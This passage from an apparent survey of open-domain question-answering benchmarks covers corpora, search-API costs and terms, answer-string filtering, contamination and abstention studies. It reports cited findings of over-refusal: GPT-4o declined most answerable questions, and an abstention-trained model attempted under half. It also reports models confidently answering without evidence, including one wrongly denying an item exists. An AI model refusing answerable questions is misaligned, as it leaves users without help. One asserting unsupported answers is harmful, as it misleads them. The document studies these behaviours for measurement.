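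Their replacement partly combines the two approaches. ClueWeb22 contains ten billion pages from the index of a commercial search engine. The team chose them with a model that predicts how likely a page is to satisfy someone who clicks on it in search results. The pages therefore resemble those that users of a real engine visit, and they stay the same for every researcher. The collection does not include the engine's ranking, so researchers have to supply their own. It also covers only part of the web. When Overwijk and colleagues followed links from the more popular pages to other websites, leaving out links in headers and footers, more than three quarters led outside the collection.

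Several recent benchmarks for systems that run their own searches use stored collections. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses the roughly 87 million English pages in the most popular part of ClueWeb22, so that other researchers can reproduce its results. *RAVine* (2025) uses about 11 million web documents from a collection based on MS MARCO, partly to avoid paying for large numbers of searches. According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus also has a fixed corpus, in which people have verified the documents that support the answers. A drawback of stored collections is that they limit which questions a benchmark can use. For one task, AgentWebBench kept only the 331 questions whose supporting documents were among its pages.

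### How search results drift

Search engines constantly add, remove and rerank pages, so the same query gives different results later. For *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023), researchers ran the same queries through Bing's API at the start of the study, a week later and two months later. They compared the results using the Jaccard score, which is the number of addresses two lists share divided by the number of distinct addresses across both. The score fell as the interval grew. The researchers warned that this makes it hard to compare systems consistently, and called for a public document set instead.

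Google's results change over time too. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated 301 queries over 73 rounds and found that the rankings became steadily less alike as the time between them increased. The study was about Google's warnings that a search may have no good results, so the rate of change may differ for trivia questions.

Scores do not always change when search results do. *Evaluating Elements of Web-based Data Enrichment for Pseudo-Relevance Feedback Retrieval* (2022) repeated an experiment from about two years earlier, in which a system learned from the text of search results how to rank newspaper articles. The search results had changed, but the system ranked the articles about as well as before. The researchers attributed this to similar vocabulary in the new results. This is less reassuring for question answering. A system that learns which words go with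 a topic can use almost any page on that topic, but a question-answering system needs a page that states the answer.

Storing the search results, as all three teams did in 2017, keeps a dataset the same when the search engine changes. Two systems tested on SearchQA years apart therefore receive the same snippets. But new questions added to the dataset may not have comparable contexts, because Google has changed since the original results were collected.

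### Search services in late 2026

Anyone repeating the 2017 procedures today would have trouble getting the search results. Microsoft shut down the Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2025, as it had announced in *Bing Search API retirement*. Dubois reports in *Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs Today* that only the largest customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, kept their access. The price of one widely used tier had already risen from $7 to $25 per 1,000 web searches in 2023, according to ITPro's *Microsoft hikes Bing Search API prices to "reflect technology investments"*.

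Microsoft now sells *Grounding with Bing* for $14 per 1,000 transactions. A language model controls when the service searches, and the customer gets the model's answer with links to its sources. Other programs cannot use this output directly, and it does not include the plain list of results that a team building a dataset needs.

Google is making a similar change. Its *Custom Search JSON API* still returns ordinary results for $5 per 1,000 queries, but only to existing customers, and it closes on January 1, 2027. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, Google invites anyone who needs to search the whole web to register their interest through a form. That service has no public price, according to Heise's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*.

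Dunn and colleagues may not have used an API. The address in their sample record begins with "/url?q=", as links do in the code of Google's ordinary results pages, so they probably copied the results from there. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* warns that copying results this way breaks Google's terms of service and stops working whenever Google changes its pages. Brave sells a competing service, so it has an interest in discouraging the practice.

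Brave does still sell plain results from its own index to anyone who signs up. Brave's *Getting started* gives a price of $5 per 1,000 requests, at up to 50 requests per second. One request returns at most 20 results, while Google's API returns ten. To match SearchQA's 50 snippets, a team would need three requests per question from Brave or five from Google. For 140,000 questions, the budget looks like this:

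| Service and results per question | Requests | Cost | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, 20 results | 140,000 | $700 | 47 minutes |
| Brave, 50 results | 420,000 | $2,100 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Google, 50 results | 700,000 | $3,500 | 70 days |

The searches would take 70 days with Google because it limits queries to 10,000 a day. An existing customer who started on December 5, 2026 would get through about 54,000 questions before the service closed.

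The real number of searches would be higher, because a team has to search for every question before it knows which ones to discard. The raw files listed in Hugging Face's *SearchQA dataset* (2020) are numbered up to 216,929, which suggests that Dunn and colleagues started with about 217,000 clues. At Brave's price, 50 results for each clue would cost about $3,250, while commissioning that many carefully written questions could cost about half a million dollars. Downloading the pages as well, as in TriviaQA, would add over a million downloads but no further search fees.

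### What builders may store and pass on

The $2,100 pays for the searches but not for the right to make a benchmark from them. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit customers from building a database of search results, redistributing them, or using them to evaluate or benchmark AI models. In 2025, Brave's documentation directed customers who wanted to keep results to a plan with storage rights. Neowin's *Brave Search API is now open for use by companies and developers* gives the launch prices of two such plans as $26 and $45 per 1,000 requests. At those prices, the 420,000 requests would have cost about $10,900 or $18,900. The current price list has no such plan, but large customers can negotiate their own terms.

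The other companies have similar rules. Google's customers may store or cache results only temporarily. Microsoft's *Bing Search API use and display requirements* prohibited copying and storing data from the old API, with narrow exceptions. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) are slightly less strict about storage. Customers may keep output as part of their own work if copyright law allows it, but they may not turn it into a database that replaces the service or use it to train or evaluate AI models.

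The older datasets contain a lot of material that these terms would now cover. SearchQA's public files include snippets, titles and URLs. TriviaQA includes the text of the pages, and its website has a notice that the University of Washington does not own the copyright in the questions or documents. CRAG includes complete pages from Brave's results and dates from when Brave sold storage rights. These releases are not a safe guide to what a new team may do, because the companies' terms have changed and the owners of the pages have rights of their own.

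Publishing only the addresses would avoid copying anyone's page, but it may not satisfy the search companies. Brave's definition of search results covers everything the API returns, including addresses. Addresses alone would also make a weaker benchmark, because every user would have to download the pages again, and some pages would have changed or disappeared.

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), a comparison of commercial search APIs, releases its code, settings and derived results, but withholds the snippets, page text and raw responses to respect the providers' policies and page owners' rights. Other researchers can repeat the searches with their own accounts, but may get different evidence and outcomes. This is acceptable for a study of search services, but it would be a serious flaw in a benchmark, because two systems tested in different months would not receive the same text.

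A licensed corpus avoids most of these difficulties. Carnegie Mellon licenses ClueWeb22 to researchers for free and charges a modest amount for disks and shipping when it has to send a copy. A team could publish its questions with a list of page identifiers, and every licensed user would have the same text. Researchers who can't store terabytes of web pages can use *DeepResearchGym* (2025), which offers a free search API for ClueWeb22 and for FineWeb, a collection of English pages gathered between 2013 and 2024.

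## Keeping only questions whose answer was retrieved

After the searches, each team had a large set of questions paired with retrieved text, but for many questions the text did not contain the answer. The teams removed these cases with an answer-string filter, which keeps a question or document only if the retrieved text contains the words of the stored answer. The filter makes the data usable for training, but it also removes failed searches from the test, and any real system has to handle those.

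### Three versions of the rule

Dunn and colleagues applied the filter to the whole context, dropping a *Jeopardy!* clue if none of its snippets contained the answer. If one snippet in fifty contained the answer, they kept the clue and all fifty snippets. Joshi and colleagues applied the filter to each document, so every web page and Wikipedia article in the main version of TriviaQA contains the answer somewhere. They dropped a question only if none of its documents contained the answer. Dhingra and colleagues used the filter to mark a subset of Quasar-T, and also released the full set.

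| Dataset | Questions before | Questions after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | about 217,000 | 140,461 | about 65% |
| TriviaQA | 110,495 | 95,956 | 86.8% |
| Quasar-T, sentences | 43,012 | 29,576 | 68.8% |
| Quasar-T, long extracts | 43,012 | 30,549 | 71.0% |

The SearchQA row is an estimate based on the numbering of the raw files. Dunn and colleagues did not publish how many clues each rule removed, so the row combines all their rules, including the three-word limit on answers and the minimum of 40 web pages.

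The share of questions kept is a poor measure of how well a search worked. A longer text is more likely to contain any given answer, whether or not the text is relevant. TriviaQA has about 17,000 words of text per question, while a hundred Quasar-T sentences come to 3,400 words at most. The filter also drops some questions for reasons unrelated to the search. For example, a page that gives the answer as "0" fails if the stored answer is "zero".

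### Why the teams filtered

The reading models of 2017 copied their answers from the text, so they could learn only from examples whose text contained the answer. Joshi and colleagues, like Dhingra and colleagues, tested BiDAF, which predicts where the answer starts and ends. Dunn and colleagues trained a model that scores every word in the context, adds up the scores of repeated words, and learns to raise the total for the correct word, which it cannot do if that word is missing. They wrote that they filtered "mainly for computational efficiency".

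That is a good reason to filter the training questions, but all three teams also produced filtered test questions. A system in actual use cannot apply the filter, because the filter requires the correct answer.

Joshi and colleagues also released their unfiltered questions, and their website recommends that version for open-domain question answering. Later researchers have tested on both filtered and unfiltered questions. *Knowledge-Aided Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) lists 25,465 and 2,068 questions for Quasar-T, which are the sizes of the filtered training and validation sets. *Multi-step Retriever-Reader Interaction for Scalable Open-domain Question Answering* (2019) uses all 3,000 test questions. If a system can only copy answers from the retrieved text and gets 50 percent on the filtered test questions, it would get about 34 percent on the full set. Published Quasar-T scores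 are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set.

### Search, reading and overall accuracy

Dhingra and colleagues separated the two sources of error with three measures. Search accuracy is the share of questions whose retrieved text contains the answer string. Reading accuracy is the share answered correctly among those questions. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. A system that can only copy gets every other question wrong, so for such a system:

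overall accuracy = search accuracy × reading accuracy

BiDAF read the ten best sentences for each Quasar-T test question. Those sentences contained the answer to 54 percent of the questions (the search accuracy), and BiDAF answered 47.6 percent of those correctly (the reading accuracy), so its overall accuracy was about 26 percent. Out of every 100 questions, it misread the text for 28, and the sentences lacked the answer to another 46. Filtering on those ten sentences would have removed the 46 and raised the score from 26 to 48 percent without any change to the model.

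GA, the other neural reader, reached the same overall accuracy with a search accuracy of only 0.44 and a reading accuracy of 0.600. Its search accuracy was lower even though it read 70 sentences per question, because it can only give one-word answers, and only 1,508 of the 3,000 test questions have one. Dhingra and colleagues counted a search as successful for GA only if the answer was a single word and appeared in the text, which limits its search accuracy to about 0.50. The reading accuracies of GA and BiDAF therefore come from different sets of questions and do not show that GA reads better.

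The formula also breaks down for language models, which can answer from memory. If M is the share they get right when the text lacks the answer, overall accuracy becomes:

search accuracy × reading accuracy + (1 − search accuracy) × M

M can be large. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the retrieved text was not enough to answer the question. With a search accuracy of 0.54, an M in that range would add 16 to 29 percentage points to overall accuracy. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from other datasets and a text can be insufficient even if it contains the answer string. But it shows that high overall accuracy no longer implies a good search.

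### The effect of retrieving more text

Dhingra and colleagues also varied how much text the reader received. As they added text, search accuracy rose and reading accuracy fell.

Adding sentences never lowers search accuracy, because it can't remove an answer that is already there, but the gains shrink quickly. In the results for individual systems, the answer was present for about 54 percent of test questions with ten sentences, 63 percent with 20, and 68 percent with all 100, so the last 80 sentences added only about five points.

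Reading accuracy falls because the reader has more wrong answers to choose from. One Quasar-T question asks which film 7-Eleven was promoting when it turned some of its stores into Kwik-E-Marts. One retrieved sentence gives the answer, *The Simpsons Movie*. Another mentions the converted stores but not the film, and a sentence about a different 7-Eleven promotion could easily name the wrong film.

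Dhingra and colleagues give this explanation, but there is probably another cause. Reading accuracy covers only questions whose answer is in the text, so longer texts bring in more questions. A question whose answer first appears in the eightieth sentence counts only when the reader gets at least 80 sentences. That sentence ranked low because it shares few words with the question, and it may contain the answer by chance. Reading accuracy would then fall even if the reader did just as well on the earlier questions.

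Extra text helps overall if search accuracy rises by a larger proportion than reading accuracy falls. Going from ten sentences to 20 raises search accuracy from 0.54 to 0.63, so BiDAF's reading accuracy could fall from 0.476 to about 0.41 before overall accuracy dropped. A simple method based on the distance between words did best with 20 sentences, while GA did best with 70. BiDAF might have done better with more than ten sentences, the most the team's computers could handle.

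### When the answer is there by chance

Training on the filtered data also relies on distant supervision, which assumes that a text supports an answer if it contains the answer string. Chen and colleagues took the method from relation extraction, the task of collecting facts from text, such as who founded which company. Distant supervision removes the need to mark the passage that answers each question, but some of the passages it accepts are false positives, which contain the answer without supporting it.

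Joshi and colleagues give the example of a question asking which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign. One text says that the campaign inspired the novel *The Guns of Navarone* and the film of the same name. Another says that *The Guns of Navarone* is a 1961 British-American war film directed by J. Lee Thompson. Both pass the filter, but the second never mentions the campaign. A model trained on the second text learns to pick any film with the right date, and it would fail on a page that listed several films from 1961.

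Chen and colleagues used stricter rules when they made training examples for DrQA. If the question contained names, they removed every paragraph that had none of them. They then scored a 20-token window around each remaining occurrence of the answer by how many words and word pairs it shared with the question, and kept at most the five best matches. These rules would probably have removed the sentence about J. Lee Thompson. They would not catch a passage that has the right names but states a different fact about them.

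### Checking TriviaQA by hand

To find out how often the assumption holds, Joshi and colleagues had one person go through 986 questions with Wikipedia text and 1,345 with web pages. They told the person to answer a question only if the documents contained the minimum facts needed. The evidence was sufficient for 79.7 percent of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4 percent of the web questions. They also used these figures as the human score.

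So between a fifth and a quarter of the questions that passed the filter lacked proper evidence. With only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed. The result still casts doubt on Dunn and colleagues' description of SearchQA as "closed-world", because they used the same kind of filter on much shorter texts and report no comparable check.

The questions that the annotator answered correctly became TriviaQA's verified sets, which have 881 questions with Wikipedia text and 1,055 with web pages. The percentages imply only about 786 and 1,014, and Joshi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

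On the verified sets, BiDAF's share of exactly correct answers to the test questions rose from 40.3 to 44.9 percent for Wikipedia and from 40.7 to 49.5 percent for web pages. Part of the gain is related to document length. BiDAF could read only the first 800 words of a document, and those words contained the answer in 83 percent of all the web documents but 90 percent of the verified ones. Truncation therefore left some verified documents without the answer, a problem the filter had been used to remove.

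The two web scores also allow a rough estimate of how often BiDAF gave the right answer from a document without sufficient evidence for it. If the verified documents are typical of all those with sufficient evidence, BiDAF must have been right on about 14 percent of the remaining documents to reach 40.7 percent overall. A test that accepts any matching string counts those answers as successful reading.

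Bad evidence also accounted for many of BiDAF's mistakes. In a sample of 100 wrong answers on Wikipedia text, no document had enough evidence to answer 19 of the questions, and for another 15 the answer was in part of the text that was not given to BiDAF.

Joren and colleagues tested the string rule more directly. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, even if that answer differs from the stored one. They labelled 115 questions and contexts by hand, without looking at the stored answers. A simple check for the answer string agreed with their labels in 80.9 percent of cases. Their figures imply that filtering by this check would keep 54 contexts, seven of them insufficient, and reject 15 of the 62 sufficient contexts. They deliberately chose difficult examples, so the error rates may be lower on ordinary trivia.

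### Training on unreliable evidence

Even a document that answers the question may repeat the answer in passages unrelated to the question. Joshi and colleagues trained BiDAF on the first occurrence. Other researchers soon looked for ways to discount irrelevant occurrences.

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Denoising Distantly Supervised Open-Domain Question Answering*, worked on whole paragraphs. One of their examples asks which country has Dublin as its capital. A paragraph calling Dublin the largest city of Ireland contains the answer but doesn't answer the question. They added a component called a paragraph selector, which estimates how likely each paragraph is to be useful. The probability of an answer is then:

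P(answer) = sum over all paragraphs of P(paragraph) × P(answer given that paragraph)

A paragraph with a selector probability of 0.05 can add at most 0.05 to any answer's score, whatever probability the reader model assigns to that answer. The selector is trained without hand-made labels. During training, a penalty pulls its probabilities toward an even split among the paragraphs that contain the answer string, but the model can move away from that split when some paragraphs predict the answer better than others. On all five datasets tested, including SearchQA, TriviaQA and Quasar-T, this worked better than giving every paragraph equal weight.

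*A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) addresses documents that mention the answer more than once. In one example, the question is which composer the pianist Clara Wieck married in 1840. The document names Robert Schumann six times, once in connection with an episode of *Seinfeld*, but only the fourth mention identifies him as her husband. Training on the first mention would teach the model to connect the question with a sentence about Schumann being a German composer.

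An older alternative was to add up the probabilities of all six mentions and train the model to raise the total. But the model can do that by raising the probability of any mention, including the one about *Seinfeld*. At each training step, Min and colleagues instead took the mention the model currently rated most likely and trained the model as if a person had marked that mention correct. As the model improves on easier examples, it should pick the right mention more often, which improves its training data. Training on a wrong early choice can make the model more likely to repeat it, so they mixed in some training on the total.

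They tested the three methods on TriviaQA questions with paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Training on the first mention gave 48.1 percent exactly correct answers, training on the total gave 47.4 percent, and their method gave 50.9 percent. The gain is small, partly because the first mention is often a good guess. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar gain on SearchQA, where a version of their reader that used only the best mention scored about three points higher than one that added up all the mentions. Today's language models write out their answers and don't need a marked position in the text, so these methods are now mostly of historical interest.

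### Missing examples of failure

Dhingra and colleagues complained that SearchQA "does not provide negative contexts not containing the answer", which makes it hard to study retrieval. This is true of whole contexts, but many single snippets in SearchQA lack the answer. A model can learn from these to rank good snippets above bad ones, but it cannot learn what a completely failed search looks like, because the dataset contains none. At the level of documents, the complaint fits the main version of TriviaQA better, since every document there contains the answer.

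A system trained on failed searches could learn to search again or to abstain from answering. Joshi and colleagues mentioned abstention in a footnote and left it to future work. Quasar-T's full set includes failed searches, but its scoring favors guessing over abstaining, because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, and a guess is sometimes right.

The questions that the filter removed, about 14,500 from TriviaQA and 13,400 from Quasar-T, could be used to test whether a model abstains when a real search fails to return the answer. Someone would first have to check them by hand, because some of the retrieved texts give the answer in other words. A model might also be able to answer from its training, in which case it would be right to reply.

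### Testing whether models abstain

Recent benchmarks test abstention directly, mostly by taking questions with good evidence and damaging the evidence. The results depend heavily on how they damage it.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that leading models could answer and introduced faults such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false assumption. Of more than 30 models, the best refused correctly in 73.0 percent of cases with a single document and 47.4 percent with several. This is a strict measure, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right kind of fault. Some models refused too often. On the single-document questions, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3 percent of the cases where it should have, but also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered.

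Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, explicitly told three small language models to abstain if the text was insufficient. When none of the five passages contained the answer string, the models answered at most 3 percent of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one passage with an edited version of a good one. For a question about who sang a particular song, for example, the name Tami Lynn was changed to Anne Archer. The models then answered 41.6 percent of the questions, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted name. Such an edited passage is sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense because it contains a definite answer. The models could not tell from the passage alone that the answer was false, so the experiment tests resistance to misinformation as much as abstention.

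Models handled ordinary missing evidence much worse in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) than the 3 percent figure suggests. The 12 models tested were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7 percent of those with sufficient evidence. Some of these models were about the same size as Setiawan's. A likely reason for the difference is that many of Chen, Hua and Xiao's insufficient texts contain part of the evidence. To answer "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", a model needs one passage naming the director and another giving his year of birth. If a passage about an award in 2019 replaces the second one, the text still covers the right film and person and contains a year.

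Chen, Hua and Xiao also show that a test of this kind can easily go wrong. For questions from a later version of SQuAD, they counted how many of the question's words appeared in the passage. Using only this count, they could distinguish answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure dropped to 57.3 percent when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A benchmark that pairs questions with random text therefore mostly tests whether a model recognizes that the text is about a different subject.

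They also looked at 1,796 pairs of texts in which both the sufficient and the insufficient text contained the answer string, so an answer-string filter could not tell the two apart. A leading language model ranked the sufficient text higher in 73.0 percent of the pairs, and the team's own small scoring program did so in 83.5 percent. Both methods improve on the string filter but are still far from reliable.

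In all these tests, a model may know the answer from its training. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) avoided this in *DeclineCraft* by using 300 questions about things added to the video game *Minecraft* after March 2025, too recently for most models to have learned about them. The models could search only older pages of the game's wiki. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so a model should say that it doesn't have the information. One model instead said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give no protection.

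Across 27 models, some tested in two settings, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1 percent without a search and 56.4 percent with one search that returned five passages. When the models could ask for up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4 percent, while their accuracy on 700 answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Returning ten passages instead of five also made the models less likely to abstain. As in the Quasar-T experiment, extra text gives a model more material from which to build a wrong answer. Larger and newer models were no better at abstaining.

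Joren and colleagues had reported that retrieval makes models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without retrieved text and on 52 percent with it. The two findings are compatible because the studies counted different questions. Joren and colleagues counted all questions, including those the retrieved text made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions a model should decline.

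Training a model to abstain more can also make it decline questions that it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to abstain more. With one search, it correctly declined 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the questions that it could have answered.

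## Keeping out answers that need no reading

A correct answer is evidence of reading only if the system had to read to get it. With quiz questions, a search may return a quiz page that prints the question and its answer together, the same question may appear in the training data, or the system may already know the fact. The teams building these benchmarks in 2017 worried most about quiz pages. General knowledge was a small problem then because their reading models could only copy from the text, but it is now the largest problem.

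### Quiz pages among the search results

A Google search for an old *Jeopardy!* clue is likely to return a page that lists the clue with its answer. To keep a program from succeeding just by matching the clue to such a page, Dunn and colleagues dropped every snippet that contained the show's air date, an exact copy of the clue, or the word "Jeopardy!", "quiz" or "trivia". If more than 50 of the dropped snippets came from one address, they inspected that address by hand and excluded it if it listed *Jeopardy!* clues with answers.

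Joshi and colleagues instead filtered TriviaQA's search results by web address. They removed all pages from the 14 websites that had supplied their questions, and any page whose address contained "trivia", "question" or "answer". They did this before downloading any pages, so the filter did not depend on what a page contained.

Quasar-T's main protection is the age of its corpus. The corpus is nearly seven years older than the Reddit post that collected the trivia questions, so it can't contain that post or any later copy of it. It could contain earlier copies of the questions, because some of the post's sources may have been online by 2009.

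To see how the two sets of rules differ, suppose the clue is "It's the only U.S. state whose name has one syllable", the answer is Maine, and the search returns seven results. The first four are quiz pages of some kind, and the last three are ordinary pages that state the fact.

| Search result | Relevant text | SearchQA rules | TriviaQA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan transcript of the show | "Jeopardy!", the air date, the clue and "Maine" | Removed | Kept |
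| Flashcard page | The exact clue and "Maine" | Removed | Kept |
| Page with "trivia" in its address | "What is the only U.S. state whose name has just one syllable? Maine" | Kept | Removed |
| A pub's blog | "Round 3: name the state with just one syllable. (Maine)" | Kept | Kept |
| Travel article | "A bit of trivia: Maine is the only state with a one-syllable name" | Removed | Kept |
| Library help page with "questions" in its address | "Maine is the only state with a one-syllable name" | Kept | Removed |
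| Encyclopedia article | "Maine is the only state with a one-syllable name" | Kept | Kept |

The SearchQA rules remove two of the four quiz pages, and the TriviaQA rules remove one. Each set also removes a different one of the three ordinary pages. Applying both sets of rules would leave only the pub's blog and the encyclopedia article. SearchQA's hand inspection would probably have caught other pages of the fan site, but not the page with "trivia" in its address, because a general quiz site may not contain any *Jeopardy!* clues.

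These mistakes can undermine the answer-string filter, which Dunn and colleagues applied afterwards. If the search had returned only the travel article and the pub's blog, their rules would have dropped the article and kept the blog. The clue would then have passed the filter only because of the blog's quiz page.

To find the remaining quiz pages, a researcher can measure how much of the question each page repeats. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, take the longest run of characters that a text shares with the question and divide its length by the question's length. The flashcard page would score 100 percent, the reworded question on the page with "trivia" in its address 71 percent, and the encyclopedia article 21 percent. The pub's blog would score 25 percent, so the measure would barely distinguish it from the encyclopedia article.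 A person or a language model has to read the blog's text to notice that "Round 3" belongs to a quiz.

### Questions that recur in training

A system can also get a test question right because it trained on a reworded version of the same question. How often this happens depends on how the builders divided their questions. Dunn and colleagues divided theirs by year to see whether a system could handle "unseen questions from the future". They used 99,820 clues for training, 13,393 from later years for validation (checking a system during development) and 27,248 for the final test. TriviaQA's standard split is random. Popular trivia questions circulate in many versions, so a random split can easily put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

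*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured the overlap between test and training data. A program found repeated answers by comparing them after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. In the version of TriviaQA that open-domain researchers use, 71.7 percent of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in training. This share is high partly because TriviaQA lists an average of 13.7 accepted forms of each answer, and a match on any of them counted.

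Repeated questions were harder to find because no two were identical. Lewis and colleagues took 1,000 test questions and looked up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each. Three expert annotators judged whether any of these meant the same thing as the test question. They found a repeat for 33.6 percent of the questions from TriviaQA, 32.5 percent from *Natural Questions* and 27.5 percent from WebQuestions, so the problem isn't limited to trivia. Two people judged 100 examples and agreed on 93 percent of them.

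Most repeats were easy to recognise. One test question was "What is measured by a Hygrometer?", and the training set had "what does a hygrometer measure?" In a sample of 100 pairs from the three datasets, 81 differed by only a word or two. A few were harder, such as two questions about the island where Saint Aidan lived. One places it in the North Sea and mentions Saint Cuthbert, while the other mentions a monastery and a 1970s folk-rock band that shares the island's name.

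Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, on new questions whose answer had appeared in training, and on questions with a new answer. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched an accepted answer. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) writes an answer after reading 100 retrieved documents. DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) finds passages with a trained retriever and copies the answer from them. BART is a language model that here answered without any documents. The last system also uses no documents and returns the stored answer to the training question most similar to the test question.

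| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| DPR | 57.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| BART | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Most similar training question | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

On repeated questions, looking up the most similar training question worked slightly better than DPR, which searches Wikipedia. Repeated questions make up a third of the test but contribute about 29 of the 67.6 points in FiD's overall score.

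The fall from 87.5 to 42.8 percent overstates how much FiD relied on repetition. As Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, answers that are new to the system tend to be obscure, because common ones such as countries and famous people have usually appeared in training. Obscure answers are probably harder to find and recognise in a text, even for a system that has never trained on TriviaQA. Testing such a system on the same three groups would show how much of the fall comes from difficulty alone.

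Nobody has published a comparable count for SearchQA. Splitting by year can still leave repeats, since *Jeopardy!* writers return to the same presidents, capitals and novels. But a system in use would also face new questions that sometimes repeat old ones. The repetition in a random split has no such justification, because it depends on how many copies of a question the builders happened to collect. To avoid all repeats, a builder has to group the questions that ask for the same fact and assign each whole group to either training or testing.

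### How much models know already

Modern language models learn from trillions of words, which cover most of what quiz writers ask about. Researchers call a test closed-book if the model has to answer from memory, and open-book if it can also read retrieved text. TriviaQA began as a test of reading, but developers now mostly use it as a closed-book test of general knowledge.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists it under "world knowledge" and reports 85.6 percent exact matches for the company's largest base model, meaning the model before its training as an assistant. The prompt included five example questions. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, gives scores for much smaller models, from 59.2 percent with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 74.9 percent with 14 billion. In 2020, FiD needed 100 documents per question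 to reach 67.6 percent. The scoring procedures may differ in detail, but a model that fits on a laptop now matches that result without any documents.

TriviaQA is also becoming less useful for distinguishing between large models. DeepSeek's previous base model scored 83.3 percent, only 2.3 points below the new one. On SimpleQA Verified, which has harder factual questions, the previous model scored 28.3 percent and the new one scored 55.2 percent.

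A closed-book score is an inexact measure of what a model knows. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, and they scored between 52.3 and 74.7 percent. One of them, OLMo-2-13B, rose from 68.6 to 81.3 percent after 100 steps of further training with rewards based on a text corpus. Such a short run is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, and probably made it better at recalling facts it had already learned.

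These scores don't show whether the models learned the facts from ordinary text or memorised the TriviaQA questions, which have been online since 2017. The difference hardly matters for measuring reading, because either way the model can answer without the context.

### Separating memory from reading

The simplest control is to ask every question twice, once with the retrieved text and once without. Researchers then have to compare the answers question by question, because the totals don't show how many answers the text changed. If a model gets 85 of 100 questions right from memory and 90 with the text, the text may have helped with five questions, or helped with 12 and misled the model on seven others. Only the questions that the model gets wrong without the text and right with it are good evidence of reading, and even some of those may be lucky guesses. These questions also differ from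 model to model, which makes it hard to use them to rank models.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applied this control to search agents, which are language models that run their own searches and open web pages. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing, the model MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5 percent correctly with every tool removed. This figure counts a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, so it is higher than a single-attempt score would be. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9 percent.

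Another control is to change the text, for example by replacing "Klingon" with "Dothraki" in every snippet of the SearchQA record about Klingon. A model that then answers "Dothraki" has used the text, while one that answers "Klingon" has either used what it learned in training or detected that the text is false. Hermann and colleagues did something similar in 2015 when they replaced the names in news stories with arbitrary codes.

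Deciding which answer deserves credit is difficult. Repeating the false name that Setiawan planted in a passage counted as a failure, but it would count as a success in a test of whether a model reads its context. The instructions for such a test have to make clear that the model should answer from the text, even if the text is false. *NeoQA* (2025) avoids the conflict by asking about news events generated for the benchmark, so a model has no true answer to remember.

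LiveBrowseComp changed what the agents could find instead of what the text said. It removed every document that supported the correct answer from the fixed corpus of BrowseComp-Plus, so the agents' searches returned only irrelevant or misleading documents. The average score for six models fell from 26.1 percent without tools to 6.2 percent with this search, although the agents could still have tried to answer from memory. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent.

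This matters for the earlier formula for overall accuracy, where M is the share of questions a model gets right when its text lacks the answer. Using the closed-book score as M would have overestimated it about fourfold here. A model can answer a question correctly without any text but get it wrong after an unsuccessful search.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the fall as a sign that agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses. Its other evidence gives this some support. More than half of the agents' queries used information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search did return a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But the fall could also have other causes. Some agents may have been cautious and given up unsupported guesses, and the misleading documents may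 have persuaded others of a wrong answer.

### Questions about recent events

The remaining control is to ask about events that happened after the model was trained. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) did this in *RealTime QA*, using much the same method as the 2017 datasets. Every Saturday they took about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*, ran each one through Google's search service, and stored up to ten articles from the same three outlets. Anyone could submit answers until the next set appeared.

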